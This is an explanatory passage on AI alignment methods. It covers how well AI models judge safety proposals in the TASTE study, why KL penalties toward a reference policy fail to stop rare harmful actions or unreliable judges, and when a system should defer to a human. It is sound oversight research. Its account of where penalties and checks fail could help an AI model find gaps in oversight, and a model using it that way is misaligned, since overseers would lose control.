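The safety proposals in *TASTE* present the same difficulty. To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident, after discussion, that one proposal was better by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the other models did about as well as guessing.

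The 77% is an estimate because the researchers who gave the comparison scores often saw only one of the two proposals each. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. These pairs also had an unusually clear winner, so agreement on ordinary pairs would be lower.

Two researchers can often agree without being accurate. If they make independent mistakes and each is right 87% of the time, they will agree on about 77% of pairs of proposals. They could agree just as often while each being right only half the time, if they had learned to like the same kinds of proposal. To find out which is true, somebody would have to carry out both projects in many of the pairs and then judge which had been more useful.

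A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so more time might well raise the figure. For now, though, a model trained on such labels would learn what busy researchers prefer, and no formal checker like the Lean kernel can identify their mistakes.

### Staying close to what people know

If nobody can judge strange states well, a developer can discourage the system from going there. The usual method starts with a *reference policy*, often the model as it was before training on people's approval, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

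training objective = average score − β × K

*K* is the KL divergence used earlier to measure how far a trained model has moved. It is the average of ln(*p*/*p*₀) over the outputs the trained policy produces, where *p* is the probability it gives an output and *p*₀ is the probability under the reference policy. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the system closer to the reference. The policy that does best on this objective gives each output a probability proportional to:

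p₀ × e^(score/β)

So a high score can make a rare output more likely, but the rarer the output was, the higher the score it needs. Suppose a reference policy that imitates human players would choose an ordinary move one time in ten and AlphaGo's move 37 one time in 10,000. Move 37 would need a score 6.9β higher than the ordinary move's to become equally likely. If people would never choose a move, *p*₀ is zero and no score can raise the move's probability above zero.

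In the earlier example, the judge rated the best-looking unfamiliar option 5.6 and the best-looking familiar one 2.8, but they were really worth about 1.1 and 2.2. Deducting 3 points from every unfamiliar option would make the system choose the familiar one, which is worth twice as much. But it would also make the system reject an unfamiliar option that was rated 5.5 and really was worth 4. Because the deduction depends only on how unfamiliar an option is, the system loses good ideas that no person would have had along with the bad ones.

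The penalty has had mixed results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it worked much like stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance from the original model. In experiments by Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, no strength of penalty worked well with unreliable judges, partly because a strong penalty also preserves the reference policy's mistakes.

A limit on the average distance also does little to stop rare disasters. Suppose a system behaves like the reference 99% of the time, and 1% of the time does something the reference would do once in a million. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.08, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 answers. A developer worried about a few terrible actions would do better to block them directly.

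The case for a penalty is much weaker when a reliable checker exists. A system searching for a proof of a fixed statement can use any argument, however strange, because the proof checker's kernel will reject it if it is invalid. A system that writes safety proposals has no such check, so a developer who lets it move far from what researchers know is relying on those researchers to recognise a good idea of a kind they have never seen.

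### Asking for help in new states

A system can ask a person what to do when it reaches an unfamiliar state, as ThriftyDAgger does, instead of avoiding such states. *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions can reduce costs, but a robot that doesn't get the help it needs may fail or become unsafe.

Asking is worthwhile only if the person is more likely to be right than the system. Let *s* be the chance that the system is wrong in a particular state, *h* the chance that the person is wrong there, *L* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of asking. The system should ask if:

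(s − h) × L > c

Methods that look for new states are meant to find states where the AI's error rate, *s*, is high, but a strange state may also raise people's error rate, *h*. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI's error rate was 12% on all the sentences and 40% on the ones where it was unsure, while people's was 19% and 29%. Asking people helped because their error rate rose less than the AI's. However, those sentences were hard rather than strange, and in a state that no person would have reached, *h* could rise more than *s*.

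A developer could try to estimate *h* separately, using a network trained on what people do, like the one that rated move 37. If the state is new to the robot but ordinary for people, the robot should ask. If it is new to both, a single confident answer from a person isn't enough reason to go ahead. A robot arm can back up to a position the operator knows well and ask again from there, but a car at motorway speed can't, so it needs a way to slow down and stop safely without relying on the driver.
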